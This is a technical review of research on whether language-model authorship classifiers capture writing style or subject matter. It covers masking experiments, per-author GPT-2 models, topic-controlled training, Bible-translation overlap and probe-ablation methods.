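Removing capitals or punctuation slightly lowered the language models' accuracy in recognising authors, but it made almost no difference to their accuracy on genres, or even improved it. This makes sense if punctuation is a personal habit that authors in the same genre do not share, although the printer may have chosen some of the punctuation in novels of this period.

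Masking names lowered accuracy by an average of 9.3% for Llama and 4.0% for Flan-T5 XL. Llama's larger drop fits the idea that it recognised characters from its original training.

Masking all the stop words and shuffling the words lowered the models' performance the most. Masking the same number of random words lowered it more than masking the stop words did, which suggests that common words are no more useful to the models than others.

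The comparison may not show this. Random masking hides some names, while stop-word masking leaves them visible, and names mattered to Llama in particular. The list of stop words also omits several function words, including "would", "could" and Hamilton's favourite, "upon", so only random masking could hide them. For Flan-T5 XL, the difference of about half a point is also too small to mean much. With 2,727 sentences and an accuracy of around 20%, a score has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of sentences alone.

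Of the nine categories of stop words, masking pronouns reduced the performance of Flan-T5 XL and the support vector machine the most, on both tasks. It reduced Llama's performance no more than the number of masked words would suggest. For authors, the number of masked words explained most of the loss, so pronouns may have had the largest effect on Flan-T5 XL only because they are so common in novels. For genres, the number of masked words did not reliably predict the loss on withheld novels, and masking pronouns affected Flan-T5 XL more than their frequency would suggest.

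Even that result may depend on which books were in the collection. The five historical novels used for training, among them *War and Peace* and *Middlemarch*, tell their stories mainly in the third person, while several of the fantasy and horror novels, such as *Gulliver's Travels* and *Dracula*, have first-person narrators. So "I" is evidence against historical fiction in this collection. The withheld novels include two first-person books, *She* (fantasy) and *Carmilla* (horror), and a third-person historical novel, *The Prince and the Pauper*. Masking pronouns would hide this clue, and a different choice of books could easily weaken or reverse it.

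The genre results therefore rest on five books rather than 300 independent sentences. Each model's scores also come from a single fine-tuning run. Hicke and Mimno calculated their error bars by resampling the test sentences, so the error bars do not show how much the scores would change if they fine-tuned the model again or withheld different novels.

### Looking inside Flan-T5

Hicke and Mimno describe three further analyses of Flan-T5 XL as probing, but none involves training a classifier on frozen activations. They could not run these analyses on Llama because the necessary values were not available in the compressed version they used.

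The first uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. Here the team is the $n$ words of a sentence, and $v(S)$ is the model's score for an answer when it has only the set of words $S$. The credit for word $i$ is its average contribution over all the orders in which the words could be added:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

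where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of words that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Suppose that a model's score for Dickens is 0.1 with no words, 0.3 with "upon" alone, 0.2 with "lamp" alone and 0.6 with both. Adding "upon" first raises the score by 0.2, and adding it second raises it by 0.4, so its credit is 0.3. The credit for "lamp" is 0.2, and the two together account for the full rise of 0.5. A sentence of 30 words has more than a billion possible subsets, so Hicke and Mimno used a faster approximation.

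The results were hard to interpret. The words with the highest average credit were mostly names and other rare words, such as "Poirot" and "Carmilla" in the genre task. (The labels on the published author and genre lists appear to be swapped.) The words with the highest total credit were "the", "of", "and" and other very common words. Both rankings may largely reflect how common the words are, since a single sentence can give a word that occurs once a high average, while tiny contributions can add up to a high total for a word that occurs thousands of times.

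In their second analysis, Hicke and Mimno examined cross-attention. One part of Flan-T5 processes the input and another produces the answer, and cross-attention weights determine how much each token of the answer draws on each token of the input. For each author and genre, they listed the 20 tokens with the most distinctive weights. Punctuation made up 16% of the tokens for authors and 12% for genres. They take this as further evidence that punctuation matters more for authors, but the five genre lists contain only 100 tokens in total, so the difference is about four tokens.

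Pronouns appeared on these lists more than any other type of stop word. "She" and "her" were the most distinctive tokens for women authors as a group, while "we", "us", "our" and "his" were among the most distinctive for men. Pronouns are function words, but their use depends on who is in the story and who is telling it, so these differences may have more to do with plot than with style. For example, "we", "us" and "our" are on the lists for Arthur Conan Doyle and H. Rider Haggard, whose novels in the collection include *The Lost World* and *King Solomon's Mines*, both stories of expeditions told by one of the travellers.

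Attention weights are also an uncertain guide to what a model uses. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) notes that methods of highlighting influential tokens are not guaranteed to reflect how the model works. Hicke and Mimno measured the weights for both right and wrong answers, and in the wrong answers they found unusually high weights on capitalised words that were probably the first in their sentences. They suggest that the model may direct attention there when it is uncertain. If so, a high weight on a sentence's first word may have nothing to do with the word itself.

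In their third analysis, Hicke and Mimno tested whether authors use the same words differently. They ran the training sentences through Flan-T5 XL without fine-tuning, averaged each word's activations across each author's sentences, and compared these averages with those for the whole collection. The fine-tuned model was better at recognising authors whose averages were unusual (a correlation of −0.57 between accuracy and similarity to the norm) and those whose test sentences resembled their training sentences (a correlation of 0.66).

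This is the only one of the three analyses that tests for more than which words occur, but the first correlation does not separate the two. When an author never used a word, the calculation counted the similarity for that word as zero. Authors who used fewer of the collection's words therefore tended to look more unusual, even if they used their words as everyone else did. A word's activation also reflects the surrounding text, so the activation for "ship" may differ between a sea story and a drawing-room conversation because of the subject matter.

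Neither correlation appeared for genres. But with only five genres, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the analysis could have missed even a strong relationship.

### A separate model for each author

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of memorised novels by training small models from scratch. They used the GPT-2 design and trained a separate model for each of eight authors: Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. Each model trained on 643,041 tokens from all but one of its author's books. Its score on a text was its average loss per token,

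$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$th of $N$ tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gives it after the earlier ones. To attribute a book, the researchers computed its loss under all eight models and chose the author whose model had the lowest.

They repeated the experiment ten times, choosing the withheld books at random, and attributed every book correctly. The method also supported the accepted view that Thompson wrote the fifteenth Oz book, which was first published under Baum's name. The Baum and Thompson models each did better on a non-Oz book by their own author, so the models had learned more than the names of Oz characters.

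The task was far easier than Hicke and Mimno's in one respect, because it used whole books. A book has thousands of sentences, so small differences in predictability add up to a clear result even if most single sentences would be impossible to attribute.

Stropkay and colleagues then trained new models on three altered versions of the books. One kept the content words and replaced every function word with a marker, another did the reverse, and the last replaced each word with its part-of-speech tag. These models were trained as well as tested on altered text, so unfamiliar input cannot explain poor results, although it might in Hicke and Mimno's experiment.

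For each author's model, a t-test compared the losses on that author's withheld books with the losses on books by the other seven. The table gives the $t$ values, with those that have a $p$-value below 0.001 in bold. A higher $t$ value means a clearer difference in favour of the model's own author.

| Author | Intact text | Content words | Function words | Part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
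| Austen | **50.6** | **25.5** | −0.5 | **5.7** |
| Baum | **48.4** | **20.6** | **9.0** | 0.0 |
| Dickens | **16.4** | **8.0** | 3.7 | **4.4** |
| Fitzgerald | **25.9** | **11.2** | **11.5** | 0.4 |
| Melville | **23.4** | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Thompson | **22.4** | 3.3 | **10.2** | 1.1 |
| Twain | **16.7** | **8.7** | **6.3** | 2.4 |
| Wells | **35.7** | **15.8** | **4.5** | **4.1** |

Content words alone worked for six authors, function words for five and tags for three. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the counts would be seven, six and four. Stropkay and colleagues conclude that both content and function words contribute to an author's signature and that grammatical structure alone is less distinctive.

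The ranking is less certain than it looks from the counts. Content words were not significantly better than function words ($p = 0.10$). The paper calls tags significantly worse than function words, but $p = 0.06$ for that comparison.

The t-test can also miss an author whose books the models would attribute correctly. It compares one model's losses on different books, and some books are harder to predict than others, whoever wrote them. Suppose Austen's model has a loss of 4.0 on a book by Austen and 4.9 on one by Melville, while Melville's model has a loss of 4.4 on Austen's book and 4.5 on Melville's. Each book has the lower loss under its own author's model, so both are attributed correctly. But Melville's model has a lower loss on Austen's book than on Melville's, so the test would find no sign that it had learned Melville's style. The researchers report attribution accuracy only for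 intact text, so it is unclear how many books the tag models would attribute correctly.

### One stopping point for four kinds of text

The results for tags also depend on how long the models trained. According to the paper, training continued until the loss on the training text fell to 3.0, a value the researchers chose by looking at samples from models trained on the intact Oz books. Using the same threshold is a reasonable way to treat eight authors alike when all the models train on the same kind of text, but it does not treat words and tags alike.

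A loss of 3.0 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens ($e^3 \approx 20$). GPT-2's usual vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, for which uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.8. To reduce the loss to 3.0, a model must learn a great deal about which words follow which. The standard English tag set has only about 45 tags, including punctuation tags, and uniform guessing among them gives a loss of 3.8.

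Some tags are also much more common than others. Imagine that eight tags each make up 10% of a text and the other 37 share the remaining 20% equally. A model that has learned only these frequencies, and nothing about order, has a loss of

$$-0.8 \ln 0.1 - 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{37} \approx 2.9$$

which is already below the stopping point. The real frequencies will differ, and the exact figure depends on how the software splits the tags into tokens. But a tag model could plausibly reach 3.0 before learning much about how its author arranges a sentence. If so, its failure to recognise the author would say little about grammar.

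The same problem affects texts with only content words or only function words, but less severely, because a single marker replaces a large share of their words and is easy to predict.

The team's code repository, ContextLab's *LLM Stylometry*, has an option to cut off results at a common loss when models trained on different versions of the text finish with different losses. The option does not apply to the t-test figures. A common loss would not make the comparison fair anyway, because reaching the same loss takes much more learning on words than on tags. It would be fairer to train each model until it stopped improving on another withheld book by the same author.

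### Word order with and without words

Shuffling the words badly hurt Flan-T5 XL's performance in Hicke and Mimno's study, while the order of parts of speech was of little use in Stropkay and colleagues' study. The two results seem compatible if we distinguish word order from grammar.

Particular combinations of words make up much of what shuffling destroys. One writer may be fond of "in point of fact" and another of "by way of example". Shuffling a sentence breaks up both phrases, and replacing the words with tags makes them identical, because each consists of a preposition, a noun, a preposition and a noun. An author's habits may lie largely in combinations like these. The function-word texts keep some of them, such as "as if it were", which may be one reason these texts worked for more authors than the tags did.

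Flan-T5 XL had never trained on shuffled sentences, so some of its drop in performance probably came from the unfamiliar input, and the experiment probably overstates the importance of word order. If the tag models stopped training too early, their results may understate the importance of grammar. Nobody has trained the same model on intact, shuffled and tagged versions of the same sentences to settle how much each matters.

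An older experiment suggests that grammar alone can do better than the tag models did. In 2018 Sundararajan and Woodard built a model of each author's grammar without any words. They used a parser to divide each training sentence into nested phrases and recorded the rules that produce this structure. For example, one rule might be that a noun phrase consists of a determiner, an adjective and a noun. They then estimated how likely each author was to use each rule and attributed a new text to the author whose grammar made its structure most probable.

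They compared this with a grammar that included the words and with a model that predicts each character from the ones before it. The first test used posts and reviews by 674 users of the film website IMDb. The other tests used articles by 13 *Guardian* writers. The test articles were either on a different topic from the training articles or in a different genre (book reviews instead of opinion pieces).

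| Test | Grammar only | Grammar and words | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb users | 27.7% | 43.5% | 64.8% |
| *Guardian* writers, new topic | 24.1% | 26.6% | 70.4% |
| *Guardian* writers, new genre | 33.3% | 28.6% | 69.8% |

Guessing would be right about 0.15% of the time on the first test and 8% on the others. Sentence structure alone was enough to identify the author of more than a quarter of the IMDb texts from among 674 people. Some of this accuracy may reflect the kind of text, because a user who mainly writes reviews will tend to use different structures from one who mainly posts short replies. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that authors barely differ in their grammar.

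The character model did much better in every test. Character sequences can capture words, endings, punctuation and common phrases. They also provide far more data than a list of grammar rules, and Sundararajan and Woodard warn that grammar's poor results on its own do not mean it is useless for representing style. They also suggest that grammar may help most when the genre changes, since adding words lowered accuracy in that test from 33.3% to 28.6%. These percentages match a total of 63 reviews, which makes the drop three reviews.

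However, high accuracy from grammatical features can be misleading. In *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose*, Janicijevic (2026) trained classifiers to sort sentences into five styles, such as descriptive and introspective, and the best scored 0.948 out of 1. It used each word's dictionary form, part of speech and grammatical relation. Rules had assigned the style labels from the same three kinds of information, so the classifier mainly had to rediscover those rules. Janicijevic acknowledges that the models learned to reproduce this definition of style rather than human judgements.

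Sundararajan and Woodard masked all the names and ran the character model again. Accuracy fell from 64.8% to 58.4% on IMDb, where authors kept writing about the same sorts of films. For the *Guardian* writers it rose, from 70.4% to 80.3% on new topics and from 69.8% to 82.5% in the new genre. Names had helped the model when the subject matter stayed the same but led to errors when it changed.

Masking names lowered accuracy on Hicke and Mimno's withheld novels, where the same improvement might have been expected because a new novel usually has new characters. Llama may have recognised the characters from its original training, and the use of a marker that was absent from fine-tuning may have lowered both models' accuracy. Some names also recur from one novel to the next. The withheld novel by William Makepeace Thackeray is *The Virginians*, a sequel to *Henry Esmond*, which was in the training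 set. Both feature the Castlewood family, and pieces of the names "Castlewood" and "Esmond" are among the tokens that cross-attention identified as most distinctive of Thackeray. Even a novel that a model has never trained on can share enough subject matter with the author's other books to identify the author.

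## How can style be tested apart from subject matter?

### When the topic identifies the author

Most people who write a lot return to the same subjects. Thackeray wrote two novels about the Castlewood family, and one Amazon customer reviews camera lenses while another reviews cookbooks. A model trained to match texts by the same author can therefore score well by matching topics. Testing it on new texts will not reveal this if the authors keep writing about the same things.

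Wang describes an experiment that separated style from subject matter using fan fiction, stories that fans write based on a book, film or series. Each author's test stories were about a fictional world that did not appear in that author's training stories. The accuracy of a classifier that used three-character strings of text fell from 100% to 44.6%.

It is hard to remove topic cues completely from a test of style. PAN, a long-running series of shared tests for authorship software, has a benchmark labelled "cross-topic". A model that used only content words reached an AUROC of 0.95 on it, even on samples chosen to control for topic. This score is a good reason to check for topic cues, but it does not prove that the benchmark rewards topic matching, because content words can also reflect style, such as a preference for "terrific" over "great".

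### Comparing people in the same conversation

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to make topic useless during training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to turn a Reddit post into a single list of numbers, an embedding of the whole text. Each training example had three posts: an anchor $a$, another post $p$ by the same author, and a post $n$ by someone else. Training of this kind minimises

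$$\max\left(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. The loss reaches zero once the other person's post is further from the anchor than the author's own post by at least the margin $m$.

Each training example had an anchor post, another post by the same author, and a post by someone else. Three sets of 210,000 examples shared the first two posts and differed only in the third, which came from anywhere in the data, from the same forum as the anchor, or from the same conversation. If two people in a conversation are discussing the same open relationship, for example, the topic gives little help in telling them apart.

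The table shows how well each model distinguished same-author pairs from different-author pairs, measured by AUROC. The columns show where the different-author pairs in the test came from.

| Training | Anywhere | Same forum | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without this training | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Other person from anywhere | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Other person from same forum | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
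| Other person from same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The model trained without any control scores best in the first column and much worse in the last. Its high score may come largely from detecting shared forums. In about 55% of the same-author pairs, both posts came from the same forum, compared with 2% of the different-author pairs drawn from anywhere. A classifier using only this information would have an AUROC of $(1 + 0.55 - 0.02)/2$, or about 0.77, which equals the model's score, although the model probably used some style as well. The model still did better than chance on the same-conversation test, where topic is misleading because the different-author pairs always share a conversation and most same-author pairs do not.

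This control creates another possible shortcut. In the same-conversation data, two posts from different conversations always have the same author. A model that could perfectly detect when posts came from different conversations would score about 0.87 on the same-conversation test without any information about style. But this shortcut would score only about 0.37 on pairs from anywhere, and the model trained on conversations scored 0.71 on those pairs, so it can't have relied on the shortcut much.

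Some content cues to authorship also remain when posts come from the same conversation. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one post mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", the same person is unlikely to have written both.

### Style against content

Matching authors is an indirect test of style, so Wegmann and colleagues also tested particular features of style directly. Suppose the anchor is "gonna be late, sorry!!" and the model must choose which of two sentences is closer to it:

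- "that film was sooo good lol" has a similar style but different content.
- "I apologise, but I will be late" has the same content but a different style.

The style-or-content test has 1,830 choices of this kind, and the score is the share in which the model places the sentence with the same style nearer. Random guessing would score 0.5. RoBERTa scored 0.05 before the author training. After training, the scores were 0.24 without topic control, 0.32 with posts from the same forum, and 0.42 with posts from the same conversation.

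A model with no useful information would score about 0.5. A lower score means that content had more influence than style on the distances. At 0.24, the sentence with the same content was nearer 76% of the time, and at 0.42 it was still nearer more than half the time. In an easier version of the test, the model matches two sentences to two anchors by style, and content gives no help. RoBERTa scored 0.80 on that version before the author training, so its embeddings evidently contained a good deal of information about style, even though content usually outweighed it.

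A high score can also mislead, because a model that placed any two sentences with the same content far apart would score 1.0 even if it could not distinguish formal from informal writing. Wegmann and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score alongside other tests. The model trained on conversations did reasonably well on these. It scored 0.71 on the easier version, the same as the model trained without control, and it matched authors about equally well whether or not the other person's post shared a topic.

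The overall score of 0.42 also combines very different scores on individual features. The model scored 0.69 on formality, 0.24 on simple versus complex wording, and no more than 0.04 on contractions and on number substitutions such as "gr8". Formality and complexity make up 89% of the test, so they largely determine the average. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) added emoji as a fifth feature and weighted all five equally, and the same model scored only 0.22.

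### Paraphrases as training examples

Patel and colleagues argue that using posts from the same conversation does not control tightly enough for subject matter. In one training example, two posts by the same author praise a Spider-Man game, while a different author asks whether there is an Android version. All three posts may belong to related discussions, but a model can still match the first two by subject.

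To control content more closely, Patel and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of near-exact paraphrases that differ in one feature of style, with 100 pairs for each of 40 features. For the active voice, the anchor might be a sentence that begins "I adored" and describes a leather bag. The matching example is an active sentence about tropical diseases, and the contrasting one describes the same bag but ends "was adored by me". A model that matched content would wrongly choose the passive sentence about the bag here.

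A model trained only on these sentences scored 0.31 on the five-feature test, and one that also used the Reddit examples scored 0.29. Much of the gain depended on training on the same features that were tested. When Patel and colleagues trained on only 34 of the 40 features to see how well the method extended to the others, the score fell from 0.31 to 0.22, and the score on contractions fell from 0.22 to zero. They had hoped that simple features would combine into more complex styles. Ostheimer, Kloft and Fellenz (2025), in *Challenging Assumptions in Learning Generic Text Style Embeddings*, tried a similar idea and found that training on low-level changes did not always capture high-level styles.

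A more recent benchmark, *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), compares these models with LUAR, which learns to recognise authors without any control for topic. It covers 40 models and 96 data sets. For the retrieval score in the table, a model ranks texts by their distance from a text by a given author. The score is the average of $1/r$ over all searches, where $r$ is the position of the first correct text. Content independence is accuracy on tests like the style-or-content test. The last two columns give AUROC for judging whether two texts have the same author, first where topic often reveals the answer and then where it does not. All scores are out of 100.

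| Model | Retrieval | Content independence | Topic helps | Topic does not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 77.6 | 10.6 | 86.6 | 61.2 |
| Trained on conversations | 45.9 | 32.3 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| StyleDistance | 49.6 | 44.2 | 75.5 | 62.2 |

LUAR is far ahead on tests where topic can help, but slightly behind when it can't. Scores on the retrieval test seem to depend heavily on subject matter. A simple baseline that counts short sequences, such as runs of characters or words, scored 51.0 on it, more than either model designed to ignore content. StyleDistance leads in content independence partly because it trained on two of the eleven data sets used for that score. Without them, its lead over the model trained on conversations shrinks from 12 points to about 2.

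LUAR's use of topic may help someone who only wants to find an author. But its high retrieval score is a poor measure of how much style it has learned.

### Masking the subject matter

*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* describes a different remedy. The researchers trained models with LUAR's design on text with many of the content words masked, then measured retrieval on normal text. One version masked only nouns, and another masked nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which make up nearly half of all tokens. Masking nouns changed the retrieval scores very little and sometimes raised them. Masking all four classes usually lowered the scores, but by less than one might expect from losing so much text.

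They repeated the experiment with a TF-IDF mask, which hides each document's most distinctive words. The table gives the retrieval scores, here between 0 and 1, for models trained and tested on the same kind of text.

| Text | No masking | 15–19% of tokens masked | 43–45% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.360 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.615 |
| Fan fiction | 0.434 | 0.416 | 0.306 |
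| Weibo posts (in Chinese) | 0.559 | 0.537 | 0.434 |

Hiding nearly half the tokens made little difference to scores on Reddit and Amazon, but lowered them by 29% on fan fiction and 22% on Weibo.

As with other retraining experiments, this does not show that a model trained on normal text ignores content words. The test text still contained content words, and even a model whose author training used only masked text might have responded to them, because LUAR builds on SBERT, a model trained to compare the meanings of sentences. Testing on masked text as well would help to rule this out.

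A model may judge authorship nearly as well with only the content words, or only the other words, as with both. Wang reports a study of Amazon reviewers in which a model judged whether two texts had the same author. It scored 0.831 out of 1 with all the words, 0.786 with the content words masked, and 0.795 with only the content words. The small loss from masking therefore does not show that content words are unimportant.

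Names are the safest words to mask. About 35% of nouns in fan fiction are names, compared with 20–22% on Amazon and Reddit. Masking only the names in the fan fiction training data improved retrieval on all three kinds of text. Sundararajan and Woodard also found that masking names helped to identify *Guardian* writers when the topic changed.

The evidence on masking other words is mixed. In the studies Wang reviews, masking often helped simple count-based models when the topic changed, but fixed masks mostly hurt neural networks trained to match authors. The studies differed in both their masks and their models, so it is unclear which explains the difference.

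Researchers can also choose features that vary little with topic. In the study of two Greek journalists mentioned earlier, a classifier told culture articles from politics articles with 79.5% accuracy. Using only 22 features that seemed neutral between the topics reduced that accuracy to 49%, no better than guessing, while accuracy at telling the journalists apart fell only from 96% to 93%. This is good evidence that a classifier can recognize a writer's habits without those topic cues, although it comes from only two writers and two broad topics.

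The researchers who masked LUAR's training text doubt that anyone can remove all of a document's content and keep its style. Masking "commence" also hides the writer's preference for it over "begin", and the pronouns left unmasked still reveal some of the subject matter.

### Rewriting the style

The same researchers also tried the reverse, changing the style while keeping the content. They used software to paraphrase each sentence of the text they were searching with, then looked for other texts by the same author. They discarded the half of each sample whose meaning had changed most, and removed the matching originals to keep the comparison fair. The table compares the author model's retrieval scores with those of SBERT, which should depend more on content.

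| Text | Author model, original | Author model, paraphrased | SBERT, original | SBERT, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |

The author model's scores could fall further because they started higher, but they also fell by a larger percentage. On Amazon, they fell by 91%, compared with 58% for SBERT. SBERT's loss suggests that it uses some style or that the paraphrases changed some of the content. Changes in meaning probably do not explain the author model's much larger loss, because its results were hardly any worse for paraphrases that preserved less of the meaning.

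This is strong evidence that the author model relied on how people wrote. It does not show whether the important cues were words or sentence structure, because paraphrasing changes both.

The paper also compares models trained on about 100,000, one million and five million authors. Paraphrasing lowered their scores by 0.169, 0.237 and 0.261, which the researchers take as a sign that better author models are more sensitive to style. But the scores before paraphrasing also rose, from 0.188 to 0.263 and 0.293. Each model lost about 90% of its score, so the larger models do not seem to depend more heavily on style than the smallest one.

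The effect of rewriting also depends on the texts. Wang describes a study in which heavy rewriting by a language model lowered LUAR's accuracy on blogs by 66.5 percentage points but did not lower it on a collection of Reuters news articles. Each Reuters journalist covered a fixed subject, so the topic still identified the author after the rewriting.

Finally, the researchers tested the author model on two tasks it had not been trained for. It had to tell whether news articles had the same topic, and whether texts belonged to the same broad style, such as poetry, song lyrics, social media posts or the works of Shakespeare. SBERT was better on topics and the author model was better on styles. We would expect this result if the author model had learned mostly style, but neither test fully separates style from subject. Lyrics and social media posts differ in subject as well as style, and some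 journalists write mainly about one topic.

### Measuring the overlap

Conversations and masks reduce the link between style and content by an unknown amount. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, used translations of the Bible to control it directly. The task is to tell which translation a passage of five verses comes from. All the translations cover the same passages, so the researchers could decide how many passages the classes shared. They define the overlap as

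$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

where $C$ is the passage, $S$ is the translation (the "style"), $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the translation, and $I(C;S)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the passage is known.

Suppose there are two translations, with 50 passages from each, and 30 of the passages appear in both. This makes 100 texts. Before seeing a text, one has an even chance of guessing its translation, so $H(S) = 1$ bit. For the 60 texts whose passage appears in both translations, knowing the passage gives no help, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. For the other 40, the passage settles the answer. The average uncertainty that remains is

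$$H(S \mid C) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6 \text{ bits}$$

so content carries $I(C;S) = 1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ bits about style, and $\alpha = 1 - 0.4/1 = 0.6$. Someone who could recognise every passage but knew nothing about style would get 70 of the 100 right: all 40 unshared texts and half of the rest.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish the American Standard Version from the Darby translation at six levels of content overlap, then tested each classifier on new passages at every level. The table shows each classifier's accuracy at the overlap level it was trained on and at complete overlap, where content could not help.

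| Overlap in training | Same overlap in test | Complete overlap in test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The classifier trained with no overlap was the most accurate on test data that also had no overlap, but it did barely better than guessing when content could not help. The classifier trained with complete overlap scored between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level of overlap tested. An ordinary test on new data would therefore have favoured the classifier that had learned the least about style.

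The test passages were absent from training, so the classifiers could not have memorised which passage belonged to which translation. They must have learned some broader difference in content. Liu and colleagues assigned the unshared passages in sequence, so each translation probably received different stretches of the Bible, with different people and events. If they had assigned the passages at random, $\alpha$ would still have been 0, but content would have helped the classifiers much less on new passages. The strength of the shortcut therefore depends on how the unshared passages differ, while $\alpha$ measures only how many passages the translations share. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores similarities between different passages.

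They also trained a probe to test how much content the classifiers kept. For each classifier, they took the activation just before its final decision, a list of 256 numbers, and trained two linear maps, one for each translation, to bring the two versions of each passage close together. The probe succeeds on a passage if its nearest neighbour in the other translation is the same passage.

The probe's accuracy was above 70% for classifiers trained with no overlap and below 10% for those trained with complete overlap. This gap grew gradually. The probe's accuracy started similarly high for all the classifiers, and after 20 passes through the training data it was still above 80% with no overlap but below 20% with complete overlap. When content could not help with the task, training evidently removed most of the information about it from this part of the network, or at least most of what a linear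 map could extract. Earlier layers may have kept that information.

### Vocabulary or sentence structure?

Because the two translations have the same subject matter, a classifier can't score 86.7% by recognising the subject, so it must have detected a difference in how they are written. That difference could be in sentence structure, but it could also be in vocabulary, such as one translator's preference for "begin" over "commence".

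Liu and colleagues removed some of the easiest lexical cues by leaving out translations with features such as unusual spelling or very archaic language, but they did not report how well word counts alone would distinguish the remaining translations. That comparison matters even more in their experiments with up to five translations, which include the King James Version and the World English Bible, because words such as "thou" and "you" would often be enough to tell those two apart.

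The Reddit experiment also leaves open whether the model represents syntax. Wegmann and colleagues sorted posts into seven groups using the embeddings from their best model and looked for what the posts in each group had in common. In one group, 97% of posts had no final punctuation mark, compared with an average of 37% in the others. In another, 90% used a curly apostrophe, which rarely appeared in the other groups. These habits have little to do with subject matter, but they are not evidence of syntax. The researchers examined the groups by hand, so they may have missed grammatical patterns that are harder to spot.

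Training a model to separate style from content may make it less sensitive to linguistic features. In the benchmark by Rivera Soto and colleagues, the smaller RoBERTa model scored 78.0 out of 100 on data sets that test individual features, without any training on authors or styles. StyleDistance scored 74.0 and Wegmann and colleagues' model scored 65.9, although both started from that RoBERTa model.

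Parallel translations would be useful for separating vocabulary from structure because their content is the same. Researchers could train a bag-of-words baseline with complete overlap, and another classifier on the same passages with every word replaced by its part of speech. If the second classifier could tell the translations apart, that would show that they differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. If word counts alone reached 87%, the Bible experiment would not be evidence that RoBERTa had learned the sentence structure of either translation.

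## Does the model use what the probe finds?

Suppose a probe can use a model's activations to tell two Bible translations apart, and the baselines show that the probe relies on sentence structure. Internal ablation can then test whether the model itself uses that information, for example to predict the next word.

### Removing one direction

The weights of a linear probe for a yes-or-no property define a direction. Let $w$ be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let $h$ be an activation. The part of $h$ that lies along $w$ has size $h \cdot w$, and subtracting it gives

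$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

If $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h \cdot w = 2$, and removing the component along $w$ gives $h' = h - 2w = (0.8, -0.6)$. The probe's weighted sum is now zero. Removing this component makes the sum zero for any activation, so the probe always gives the same answer. Researchers make this change at one layer, run the later layers on $h'$, and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Many take a large loss to mean that the model needs the property, and no loss to mean that it does not.

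*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-number example to show that removing the direction a probe reads may not remove the property. Suppose an activation holds a property $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on $h'$ can read $y$ perfectly from the second copy. The model's accuracy collapses if the later layers use only the first copy and stays the same if they use only the second. Since $y$ is still present in both cases, neither result shows how the model would perform without it. A collapse does show that the model relied on the removed direction, but that direction may carry other information besides $y$.

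Jiang checked for this in small four-layer networks with five different designs, trained on three tasks that require keeping track of a changing state. In the parity task, the network receives a string of 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The other two involve combining permutations and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the same layer. Its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 networks.

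### Removing every direction a probe can find

The obvious remedy is to keep going until no probe works. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a procedure for this called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and remove its directions too.
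4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label.

The nullspace of a classifier is the set of directions that don't affect its output, and each round keeps only the part of the representation $h$ that lies in those directions. If $h = (y, y)$, one round removes both copies of $y$ when the classifier weights them equally, but it takes two rounds when the first classifier uses only the first copy.

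Removing many directions can harm a model whatever they encode. Jiang therefore compared each erasure with the removal of an equal number of random directions, and measured the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that was lost:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

On parity and permutations, removing a single direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger subspace lowered it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network design, while removing random subspaces lowered it by no more than 3.9%. The single-direction test had made it look as if the networks did not use representations that they in fact depended on.

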